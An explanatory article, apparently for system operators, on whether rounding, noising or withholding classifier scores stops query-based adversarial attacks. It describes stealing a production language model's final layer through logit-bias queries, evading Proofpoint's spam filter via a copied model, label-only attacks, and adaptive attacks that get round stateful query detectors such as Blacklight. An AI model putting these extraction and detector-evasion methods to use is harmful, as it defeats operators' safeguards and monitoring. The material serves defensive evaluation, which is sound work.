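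Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these two features together. Suppose the attacker wants the logit *z*ᵢ of an unlikely token. They add the same large bias *B* to it and to a reference token *r*, which pushes both into the visible list. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the bias:

ln *p*ᵢ − ln *p*ᵣ = (*z*ᵢ + *B*) − (*z*ᵣ + *B*) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ

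The attacker can repeat this for other tokens to rebuild the whole list of logits, up to a constant. The model calculates its tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the attacker can find the length of that internal list by collecting the logits for different prompts and counting how many of these lists are linearly independent. The same lists reveal the model's last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

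Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered this layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models' internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's list and estimated that recovering its layer would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a language model, so this was far from a full copy.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. At OpenAI, a user's bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. This blocks the subtraction, but the bias can still change which token the model chooses. An attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, which equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. If the gap is at most 40, about 16 rounds of bisection are enough to measure it to within 0.001. As in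 the label-only attacks on image classifiers, the attacker uses labels to measure a continuous number. To prevent this, an operator has to remove the bias feature or restrict it, for instance by letting users block tokens but not promote them.

### The Proofpoint case

The clearest real example of scores that users didn't need comes from Proofpoint's email filter, which uses machine learning to block spam and malicious messages. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the security company Silent Break Security noticed that the filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Headers are technical lines that most people never look at, but any recipient can read them.

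According to MITRE's catalogue entry on the case, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. They compared the scores and chose one that reflected how safe the filter considered a message, generally a number between 1 and 999. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, then studied this copy offline to find words that raised or lowered the score. Adding favourable words to malicious emails improved their scores from the real filter and let the emails evade detection. The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634, and the entry describes the scores in the headers as the means of building the copy.

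Without the headers, the attacker would learn only whether a message arrived. If the filter simply added up weights for 10,000 words, about 10,000 precise scores would be enough to find them all. If using only labels takes 50 times as many queries, as in the two-class experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker would have to send about 500,000 emails, which would be slow and conspicuous.

But the attacker doesn't need all the weights. MetaMind's classifier was vulnerable to attacks made using a copy that misread a third of the digits. A rough copy of an email filter, trained on which messages arrived, might be enough to identify some words that help an email get through. Someone with a mailbox behind the filter could also skip the copy and keep adding harmless words to one malicious email until it arrived. Removing the scores from the headers would have barely affected recipients and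 made the researchers' method much slower, but the filter would have kept the same weakness.

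## Can coarse or noisy answers hide whether an attack has worked?

Coarser or noisier scores can't hide a successful attack from anyone who sees the label, because success means the label has changed. Random errors in the labels only force the attacker to repeat the query. An operator can hide success by withholding the decision, but many services exist to give people that decision. Even if the operator withholds it, attackers can often infer it from what happens next or test the attack on another copy of the system.

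### What the attacker checks

MITRE's catalogue lists "Verify Attack" (AML.T0042) as a separate technique, in which attackers check that an attack works, either through the model's query interface or on an offline copy. The check gives them confidence in the attack and lets them choose when to use it. They may verify an attack once and then use it on many devices that run the same model, or test an image digitally before showing a printed version to a camera. MITRE warns that verification may be hard to detect, because attackers need only "a minimal number of queries" or can work offline.

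In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, already had the target model and its data, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study. The team crafted adversarial inputs offline, submitted them to an exposed interface to confirm that they worked on the production system, and then replayed them in the actual attack. Rounding the interface's scores would not have affected the crafting, and the team needed only the outcome to confirm that the inputs worked.

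Attackers may also have to check that the altered input still does its job. For the cat photograph, they can do this by looking at it. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attacker who disguises malicious files and sees only whether the detector accepts or rejects each one. The attacker also uses a separate tester to check whether a disguised file is still malicious. They can run this test in private, so the detector's operator has no influence over it.

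### One label is enough

An attacker can check whether an altered photograph of a cat fools the service by submitting it once. If the service labels it "fox" instead of "cat", the attack has worked. Rounding the scores, adding noise to them or replacing them with misleading ones doesn't hide this result as long as the service returns the label it acts on.

MITRE's claim that output obfuscation makes it harder for attackers to verify that an attack has worked is more plausible for labels than for scores. The revised description of the measure includes labels among the outputs an operator might withhold or make less precise. For example, a service could answer "animal" for both cats and foxes. The attacker who turned the cat into a fox would then see no change, but neither would any user, so the attack would matter only if the operator used the finer label internally. An attacker who turned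 the cat into a lorry would still see the answer change.

Checking can be risky, though. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that many security systems look for bad content, and that a flagged query can lead to throttling or a suspended account. But a classifier doesn't flag the inputs that fool it, so these penalties fall mainly on failed checks. An attacker whose inputs work 90% of the time can check ten of them and expect one flag, however precise the scores are.

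### How firmly the attack has worked

With precise scores, the attacker can see how far past the decision boundary the image lies, which a single label doesn't show. The finished example from the first section scored 0.5033 for fox and 0.4554 for cat, so it had barely crossed. Compressing the file, photographing a print of it or updating the model might easily turn the answer back to "cat". An image that scored 0.95 for fox would probably withstand these changes better.

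An attacker who sees only labels can estimate how often an adversarial image keeps its label after changes such as compression, cropping, resizing or darkening. They submit 50 copies, each altered differently. If 45 of them still get the label "fox", the image survives about 90% of such changes, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar count in place of the confidence score, which they couldn't see, when they crafted adversarial examples from labels.

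With random noise as the alteration, the count also gives a distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a share *p* of the copies keep the label and the boundary is roughly flat, then:

distance past the boundary ≈ σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here the attacker uses the formula for the guaranteed radius in randomised smoothing. An image that keeps its label in 84% of noisy copies is about one standard deviation of the noise (σ) past the boundary, and one that keeps it in 98% is about 2σ past. If every copy keeps the label, the attacker increases the noise until some lose it.

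Another method is to blend the adversarial image with the original and use bisection to find the point where the label changes back, which takes about ten queries. If the label is still "fox" when the attacker has reduced the change to 60% of its full strength, the attack has some margin.

Testing altered copies of an adversarial image gives better evidence of whether it will survive changes than a score does, because the score applies only to the uploaded file. An attacker can compress the image and upload it again or, if it will be shown to a camera, print it, photograph it from several angles and upload the photographs. Neither scores nor altered copies reliably predict the effect of a model update, but a single query after the update shows whether the image still works.

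Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries needed to get this information from one to perhaps 50. That makes little difference to an attacker with one valuable image. An attacker preparing 10,000 images would need half a million queries, but could test a small sample instead.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

An operator could make labels less reliable by returning a wrong one at random. Suppose there are two possible answers and 10% of them are wrong, independently each time. A single query then misleads the attacker 10% of the time. If they query the image five times and take the majority, they are wrong only when at least three of the five answers are wrong:

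10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

The attacker can save queries by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead. If 40% of answers are wrong, for instance, they can stop once one answer has appeared 12 more times than the other. The table shows how many queries reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to about 1% or less.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Majority vote | Stopping early, on average |
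|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4 |
| 20% | 13 | 7 |
| 30% | 31 | 15 |
| 40% | about 130 | 59 |

Even in the last row, it is still practical for an attacker to check one finished image by repeating the query. Honest users normally ask once, so they would get a wrong answer two times in five. If 50% of answers were wrong, repeating the query would reveal nothing, but the answers would also be useless to everyone else.

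Wrong labels cause more trouble when the attacker has many candidates and few of them work. Suppose 10 images out of 1,000 work and 10% of the answers are wrong. After one query each, about 9 of the working images and 99 of the others will appear to work, so only about 8% of the apparent successes are real. Testing each of those 108 images nine more times takes 972 queries and will usually eliminate all the false ones.

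A service could tie its errors to the image, so that resubmitting an image always returns the same label. But if the service also acts on that label, the attacker already knows what label the real attack will get. If the service shows a wrong label and acts on the right one, the attacker can submit near copies of the image instead, as with noisy scores.

When the service acts on a label that varies from one query to the next, no image succeeds every time, so the attacker wants to know how often a given image succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*¹⁰, which is below 5% whenever *p* is below 0.74. Ten straight successes therefore show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 74%. Showing that it is above 90% takes 29 straight successes. These figures assume that the attacker chose the image before the test. If the attacker tried hundreds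 of images and kept the one with the longest run, that run would exaggerate the image's success rate.

An attack may not need a high success rate. An image that works 60% of the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, so moderate noise offers little protection when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

### When the attacker sees no decision

A service that never reveals its decision gives an attacker no feedback for refining an attack, whereas rounding a score only makes the feedback less detailed. In their survey of attacks, Suya and colleagues treat the detail of the answers and the ability to send queries interactively as separate dimensions.

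Researchers call the extreme case the no-box setting. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as one where the attacker has no access to the target's outputs or training data, only a few samples that the target probably classifies correctly. The attacker can't check whether an attack works on the target, so they have to build it on a proxy model and rely on it transferring.

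Attackers can still estimate an image's chance of fooling the target by crafting it on some public models and testing it on others. An image that fools nine out of ten models it was not crafted on will probably fool an ordinary classifier of the same type. This is weaker evidence than a label from the target, because the target may have been adversarially trained or may receive its images through a different camera.

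Some attackers don't need to know in advance whether an input will work, because they can try several. If each input has a 20% chance of working and the results are independent, at least one of ten will work 89% of the time. But inputs crafted in the same way tend to fail together, so the true figure is lower. Withholding the model's decision is therefore most useful where a failed attempt is expensive or exposes the attacker.

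### Mail filters and moderation queues

A spam filter can hide its decision with little inconvenience to anyone else by moving the message to a junk folder or discarding it without notifying the sender. Mail operators also suppress bounce messages, and they block remote images because loading one from the sender's server reveals that somebody has opened the message.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) describes an easy way for a spammer to find out which messages get past a public email system's filter. The spammer opens a dummy account on the system, sends the messages to it and sees which ones arrive, without any help from the real recipients. This works best when the provider filters everybody's mail the same way. If the filter adapts to each user, or the target is a company with its own private filter, a message that reaches the dummy account may still fail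 to reach the victim.

Delaying each decision would hinder an attacker who is crafting an image through repeated queries far more than one who is checking whether a finished image works. Published tests of delayed moderation are scarce, but the difference follows from simple arithmetic. If a platform takes a day to decide on each post, an attack that needs 200 queries in sequence takes 200 days. Checking a finished image takes only one day, and the attacker can submit 100 images at once and keep those that survive. Reviewing posts in batches has the same weakness, since the attacker eventually sees which posts are still up.

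The platform could go further and show rejected posts only to their author. The attacker would then need a second account to check whether a post got through. This is easy on a public platform, but harder in a private group or where the operator can link the two accounts.

Response times can also reveal the decision. Suppose a platform answers "received" to every upload but sends suspicious images through an extra check, which raises the average response time from 200 to 260 milliseconds. If random delays have a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, an attacker who guesses from one response time will be wrong 31% of the time. Averaging the times from 22 uploads of the same image reduces the error rate to about 1%. The operator can prevent this by replying before the classifier runs, or by always replying after the same interval.

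Operators also leak scores they never meant to publish. Another technique in MITRE's catalogue, *Discover AI Model Outputs*, covers class scores that attackers find in logs or in a service's responses. The Proofpoint headers leaked scores this way. If the response still contains the decision, hiding it on the screen does not keep it from an attacker who reads the response.

### Fraud scores

A bank or government agency can hide a fraud score from applicants, but they usually find out whether they were paid. In one case in MITRE's catalogue, a man got past ID.me's automated identity checks and filed at least 180 false claims for California unemployment benefits between October 2020 and December 2021. He put photos of himself in wigs on fake driving licences and wore the matching wig in the selfie that the system compared with each licence. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him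 at least $3.4 million.

He could tell from each accepted selfie that the disguise had worked, and from each payment that the claim had succeeded. Rounding the fraud score more coarsely would not have hidden either result. He did not craft adversarial examples in the mathematical sense, and the case study doesn't describe him measuring any score.

ID.me and the state eventually identified the fraud and reported it to federal authorities, and in 2023 a court sentenced the fraudster to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. A payment proves that a claim has passed the first check, but investigators may still examine it later. An operator can therefore hide whether an attack has worked by letting a suspicious transaction appear to succeed during an investigation. This false "yes" is worse for the attacker than no answer. The operator bears the losses in the meantime,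 so this is practical only if it can reverse the payment or limit its size.

### Rehearsing on another copy

If the target is a product, an attacker can often buy one and test attacks on it in private. Criminals already do much the same with antivirus software. In 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four domains that sold services for hiding malware (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*). The services included counter-antivirus tools, which show whether antivirus programs will detect a file. According to court documents, investigators who bought services from the sites undercover found links to known ransomware groups.

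AVCheck was one of the best-known services. According to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, criminals disguised their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar service and deployed it only if it went undetected. The Dutch police called using such services an "essential step in deploying malware", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

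The AVCheck case is better evidence of real attackers verifying their work than MITRE's own catalogue provides. All seven case studies that PromptRiskDB lists under "Verify Attack" are exercises by researchers. The AVCheck case shows that criminals will pay to verify an attack outside the victim's system, where the victim can't control how precise the answers are. It doesn't show how often they test inputs against machine-learning models in particular, because antivirus programs also use fixed rules and lists of known malware.

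Physical systems are open to the same approach. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) suggests that an attacker could take a self-driving car apart, replace the input signals with their own and measure the outputs. This would give the attacker a query interface even if the manufacturer never meant to provide one. They could also put the car back together and drive it past an altered road sign to test the effects of distance and lighting as well.

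An attacker can sometimes rehearse an attack without buying the product. MITRE notes that many applications use the same underlying models through an interface, and so share the same vulnerabilities. An attacker can find a weakness through their own account with the model's provider, then use it against an application that reveals much less. If the application adds its own filters or training, the rehearsal only approximates the real attack.

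Operators can make rehearsal harder by controlling access. MITRE recommends serving models from the cloud instead of installing them on devices. It also recommends restricting access to stored models, a measure it links directly to verification. Neither measure helps if the attacker can get an account. When MITRE's red team carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service in a 2020 exercise, it also used valid accounts and the service's programming interface.

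A system hides its decisions best when its model is private and it has no public accounts or copies for sale. One example is a camera network that silently alerts guards when it recognises somebody on a watchlist. A person wearing an adversarial pattern on their clothes can't tell whether it has worked until the guards arrive, and even if nobody comes, the guards may have decided to wait. Rounding the network's scores adds no protection against outsiders, because they never see the scores.

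## When does the added number of queries stop an attack?

Withholding or coarsening scores stops an attack only if the extra queries take more money, time, accounts or other resources than the attacker can easily get. The extra queries for one image on a commercial service often cost less than a dollar. They are a bigger obstacle where the operator strictly limits queries per account, recognises the query pattern of an attack, or bans users whose inputs the classifier flags.

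### The cost of one adversarial image

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier, using 100 photographs for each. The four attacks below each succeeded on at least 99% of the photographs. The table shows how much their average number of queries would cost and how long it would take under Google Cloud Vision's 2019 terms. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) report those terms in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* as $1.50 per 1,000 queries and at most 1,800 queries a minute. The last column instead assumes a limit of one query a minute.

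| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Queries | Cost | Time at 1,800 a minute | Time at 1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | Any wrong label | 346 | $0.52 | 12 seconds | 5.8 hours |
| SurFree | Label | Any wrong label | 645 | $0.97 | 22 seconds | 10.8 hours |
| NES | Scores | Targeted | 14,324 | $21.49 | 8 minutes | 9.9 days |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 13,237 | $19.86 | 7 minutes | 9.2 days |

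Without scores, an attacker who will accept any wrong label pays 45 cents more per image. The attack also takes ten seconds longer, or five hours longer under the strict rate limit. The two targeted attacks had different limits on how much they could change the image, so their similar costs don't show that scores are useless to an attacker.

Removing the scores was a much greater obstacle in 2018. The targeted label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries, which would cost $4,050 at this price.

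OWASP advises operators to estimate how many queries an attack requires and calculate how long a rate limit would make those queries take. In OWASP's example, 10,000 queries at one a minute take about 167 hours, or seven days. That may be slow enough, especially if the operator is also watching for attacks. But at the same rate, the SurFree attack would finish in less than half a day.

Extra accounts shorten the delay. An attacker with ten accounts can use them in turn and send ten queries a minute, even if each query depends on the previous answer. The 10,000 queries then take 17 hours, and SurFree takes 65 minutes. OWASP suggests a combined cap for all users, though this can lock out honest customers when the service is busy. It also suggests identity checks and other measures that make accounts harder to create.

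Suppose a service allows each account 500 queries in total. An attacker with one account could complete an average Square Attack but not an average SurFree attack, so hiding the scores would stop them. With a second account, they could complete either. Coarser output therefore protects an image only if the attacker has enough queries for the best attack that uses scores but not for the best one that works without them.

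The difference in cost adds up over many images. For 10,000 photographs, Square Attack would cost about $5,200 and SurFree about $9,700. But an attacker at that scale has a strong reason to craft the images on a proxy model, which takes few or no queries to the target.

### Recognising a search in progress

A search for an adversarial example usually involves sending many nearly identical images, which most honest users have no reason to do. A service that uses stateful detection stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If it finds too many close matches, it rejects the query or blocks the account.

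Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a neural network to convert each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. Their detector measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, and the service cancels the account if that distance is too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On a service with a million legitimate queries a day, that rate would cause 1,000 false alarms, and they acknowledge that an operator may need a lower rate.

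In targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while the label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, so the detector in effect limits each account to about 50 similar images. An attack that needs twice as many queries therefore needs about twice as many accounts. The most successful attack designed to evade the detector disguised each query. It succeeded on 76% of images but still triggered an average of 97 detections per success.

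Newer attacks need far fewer accounts because they need far fewer queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that when any wrong label counted as success, Square Attack could defeat this detector with an average of two accounts, and SurFree with three.

Extra accounts don't help against Blacklight, a later system that compares each query with those of all users. As Feng and colleagues describe it, Blacklight computes a compact fingerprint of each image and rejects any query whose fingerprint is too close to an earlier one. The operator clears the stored fingerprints about once a day. Blacklight's developers estimated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for this reset each time.

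Feng and colleagues then designed attacks that use the rejections to work out how different the queries need to be, since each rejection means that two images were too similar. The extra queries would cost an estimated $1 to $18 on a commercial service.

Li and colleagues responded with query provenance analysis, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. The service links each new query to the most similar earlier one. An attack produces a large branching tree of related images, even if no two are similar enough for Blacklight to reject. Legitimate queries mostly form small, scattered groups. The service uses a statistical test to find unusually large groups and a neural network to check whether they have the structure of an attack.

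The table shows success rates on ImageNet, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Ordinary attack on Blacklight | Adaptive attack on Blacklight | Adaptive attack on query provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 100% (10,551) | 0% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 0% | 84% (173) | 0% |
| SurFree | Label | 0% | 93% (1,006) | 0% |
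| HopSkipJump | Label | 0% | 50% (27,620) | 0% |

Against Blacklight, SurFree needed nearly six times as many queries as Square Attack, although the two attacks had different limits on how much they could change the input. At Google's 2019 price, SurFree's queries would cost only about $1.50.

Across four image collections, the adaptive attacks succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 4% of the time against query provenance analysis, a newer detector. Query provenance analysis needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, so attacks that need fewer can get through. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack still succeeded against it on 20% of images. QEBA, which uses only labels, succeeded on 18%, so some attacks would get through even if the model hid its scores.

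The new detector may be weaker than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, the adaptive strategies Li and colleagues tested are all older than their defence. Second, they estimate that an attacker who stopped at each detection and waited for the daily reset would need an average of 333 days per image, but slow attacks raise that average. The same calculation gives 19 days for Square Attack on ImageNet and 35 for SurFree.

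Honest users sometimes send near-duplicates too. When Li and colleagues submitted frames from ordinary videos, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of them, while query provenance analysis flagged 0.23%. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on what attackers and honest users send and on how the detector measures similarity.

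These detectors can't recognise a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't use the target model to search for an adversarial example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with a form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error rate under one transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### When a flagged image can cost an account

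For services that ban users who upload forbidden content, Debenedetti and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as:

total cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

A query is flagged if the classifier assigns it to the forbidden class. Label-only attacks get many flags because they send queries on both sides of the decision boundary. The table shows median counts on ImageNet, with the photograph's original class as the forbidden one.

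| Attack | Limit on the change | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Largest | 328 | 244 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| HopSkipJump | Overall | 1,752 | 953 |
| Boundary Attack | Overall | 4,555 | 3,843 |

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flags by replacing bisection with a search that starts on the permitted side and approaches the boundary in small steps. On a line divided into 1,000 steps, bisection takes about ten queries and produces about five flags. The step-by-step search takes about 500 queries on average but produces only one flag.

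Attacks redesigned in this way produced 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags. For RayS on ImageNet, the number of flags fell from 244 to 103, but the attack needed about three times as many unflagged queries. The redesigned HopSkipJump was much less practical, because it produced only 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flags and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual content that returns only a whole number from 1 to 5. Label-only attacks worked despite this very coarse output. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries per image, 172 of them flagged, to fool the detector on half of the 200 test images with changes of up to 32/255. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta did, the attacks would use up 25 and 12 accounts per image, respectively.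 The 32/255 limit is four times the common limit of 8/255, and the changes were noticeable but left the content recognisable.

Precise scores are less useful to an attacker who wants to avoid flags. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that existing score-based attacks start from the forbidden original, so nearly every query before the first success is flagged. An attacker who uses only labels can make many of their queries with permitted inputs, which aren't flagged. Hiding the scores may therefore do little to stop an attacker who mainly wants to avoid a ban.

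Unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider an attacker on X, where an account can post 2,400 times a day and might survive ten violations. The redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the million unflagged ones would fill the daily post limit of about 400 accounts.

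Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that account for both the number of queries and how many are flagged. When a flagged query counted 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, their version of HopSkipJump made changes about half as large as the original attack's for the same weighted total of queries.

Operators can monitor flagged queries without changing the scores. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries would make defenders suspicious.

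### Defending only the uncertain inputs

Aithal and Li's boundary defence adds noise to the scores only when the top score is below a threshold. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of threshold to switch on other defences, such as input noise.

On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier had an accuracy of 95%. When the service added noise of 0.05 to every image, accuracy fell to 82%, and PopSkipJump, the label-only attack built for noisy answers, failed on 71% of images. When the service added noise only to uncertain images, those with a top score below 0.8, accuracy was 94%, but the attack failed on fewer images (59%).

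The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. PopSkipJump failed on 97% of photographs even without a defence, so that test could show almost no benefit from adding one. Compressing uncertain images raised the share that withstood SurFree from 61% to 82%, while accuracy fell by about one point. Each robustness figure comes from only 100 images. In the same compression test on CIFAR-100, the share that withstood the attack jumped between 47% and 94% as the threshold changed, so the individual results are not very reliable.

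### What honest users and auditors lose

A less precise score gives users less information, even when the label stays correct. If a medical model is well calibrated, 4% of the scans with a score of 0.04 show the disease, and users can choose a threshold based on how harmful a mistake would be.

Suppose a hospital sends every scan with a score above 0.03 to a specialist. If the service rounds scores to one decimal, every score below 0.05 appears as 0.0, so the hospital can't apply its threshold. If 2,000 scans score between 0.03 and 0.05, averaging 0.04, a hospital that reviews only scans shown as 0.1 or more will miss about 80 cases.

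Rounding also makes it harder to decide what to review first. Suppose moderators can check 500 of 2,000 posts whose scores are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. With precise scores, they would choose the highest 500 and find about 69 violations. If every score is rounded to 0.1, they would have to choose at random and would find about 50.

The operator can avoid some of this loss by applying each customer's threshold to the exact score and returning only "review" or "no review". But customers shouldn't be able to change the threshold freely, because an attacker could use bisection to recover a score to three decimals in about ten queries. Another option is to give precise scores only to customers whose identity the operator has checked.

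Outside auditors also learn less from labels than from scores. Suppose an auditor changes the name on 1,000 job applications to test whether it affects a classifier's score. The change moves the score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across applications. The measured effect would typically be 6.3 standard errors from zero with scores, and about 2.2 with labels if the scores are spread evenly around the cut-off. The auditor would then need about eight times as many applications to reach the same certainty from labels. Rounding the scores to two decimals would make almost no difference, because the rounding errors would average out.

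Stateful detection can also interfere with the same audit, because the paired applications look like an attacker's probes. A detector like Blacklight, which can reject a query based on one close match, might reject the second application in every pair. Auditors may need an exemption from the detector as well as precise scores.

### How likely is an attack?

Operators also have to consider whether anyone is likely to attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most deployed systems have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial examples. It recommends first looking for ways to reduce the risk by changing the system around the model.

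Their simplest calculation assumes that an adversarial error costs as much as an ordinary one and that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. If *A* is the model's accuracy and *p* is the share of its inputs that are adversarial, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting for a robust model is:

acceptable loss = *A* × *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the acceptable loss is 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Coarse output justifies a smaller loss because it leaves many attacks possible. If it stopped one attack in ten, users should lose no more than the equivalent of about 0.1 points of accuracy.

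Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the result changes if attacks do much more damage than ordinary errors. A bank can often recover money from an honest customer after a mistaken loan, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial but each successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is again about 0.94 points.

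The argument is convincing for internal tools that outsiders can't query and have little reason to fool. It is weaker for fraud detection, malware scanning and content moderation, where people profit from mistakes. Operators of those systems may also underestimate *p*, because a successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary accepted input.

### A test plan for operators

An operator can find out whether coarse output helps a particular service by attacking it under the limits a real attacker would face.

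1. Set the budget. Decide how many accounts and how much time a plausible attacker would have, then apply the service's own limits. At one query a minute, ten accounts can send 100,800 queries in a week. If each account survives only seven flags, the same attacker can afford just 70 flagged queries.
2. Attack with scores. Run a fast method such as Square Attack against the exact scores and then against the planned output. Use several hundred inputs and the real interface, because file formats can make an attack harder. With 500 inputs, the standard error of a success rate is at most about two percentage points.
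3. Attack with labels. Try methods suited to different limits on the change, such as RayS and SurFree, and count flagged queries separately. If flags lead to bans, include attacks designed to avoid them.
4. Attack with a proxy. Submit examples crafted on public models, then use the target's labels to improve the ones that fail.
5. Attack adaptively. Give the testers full details of the rounding, noise and query detection, and ask them to redesign the strongest attacks.
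6. Compare the most successful attack before and after the change in output, at the same budget. If its success rate barely falls, return the scores that honest users need and spend the effort on the model, the account limits or query detection instead.
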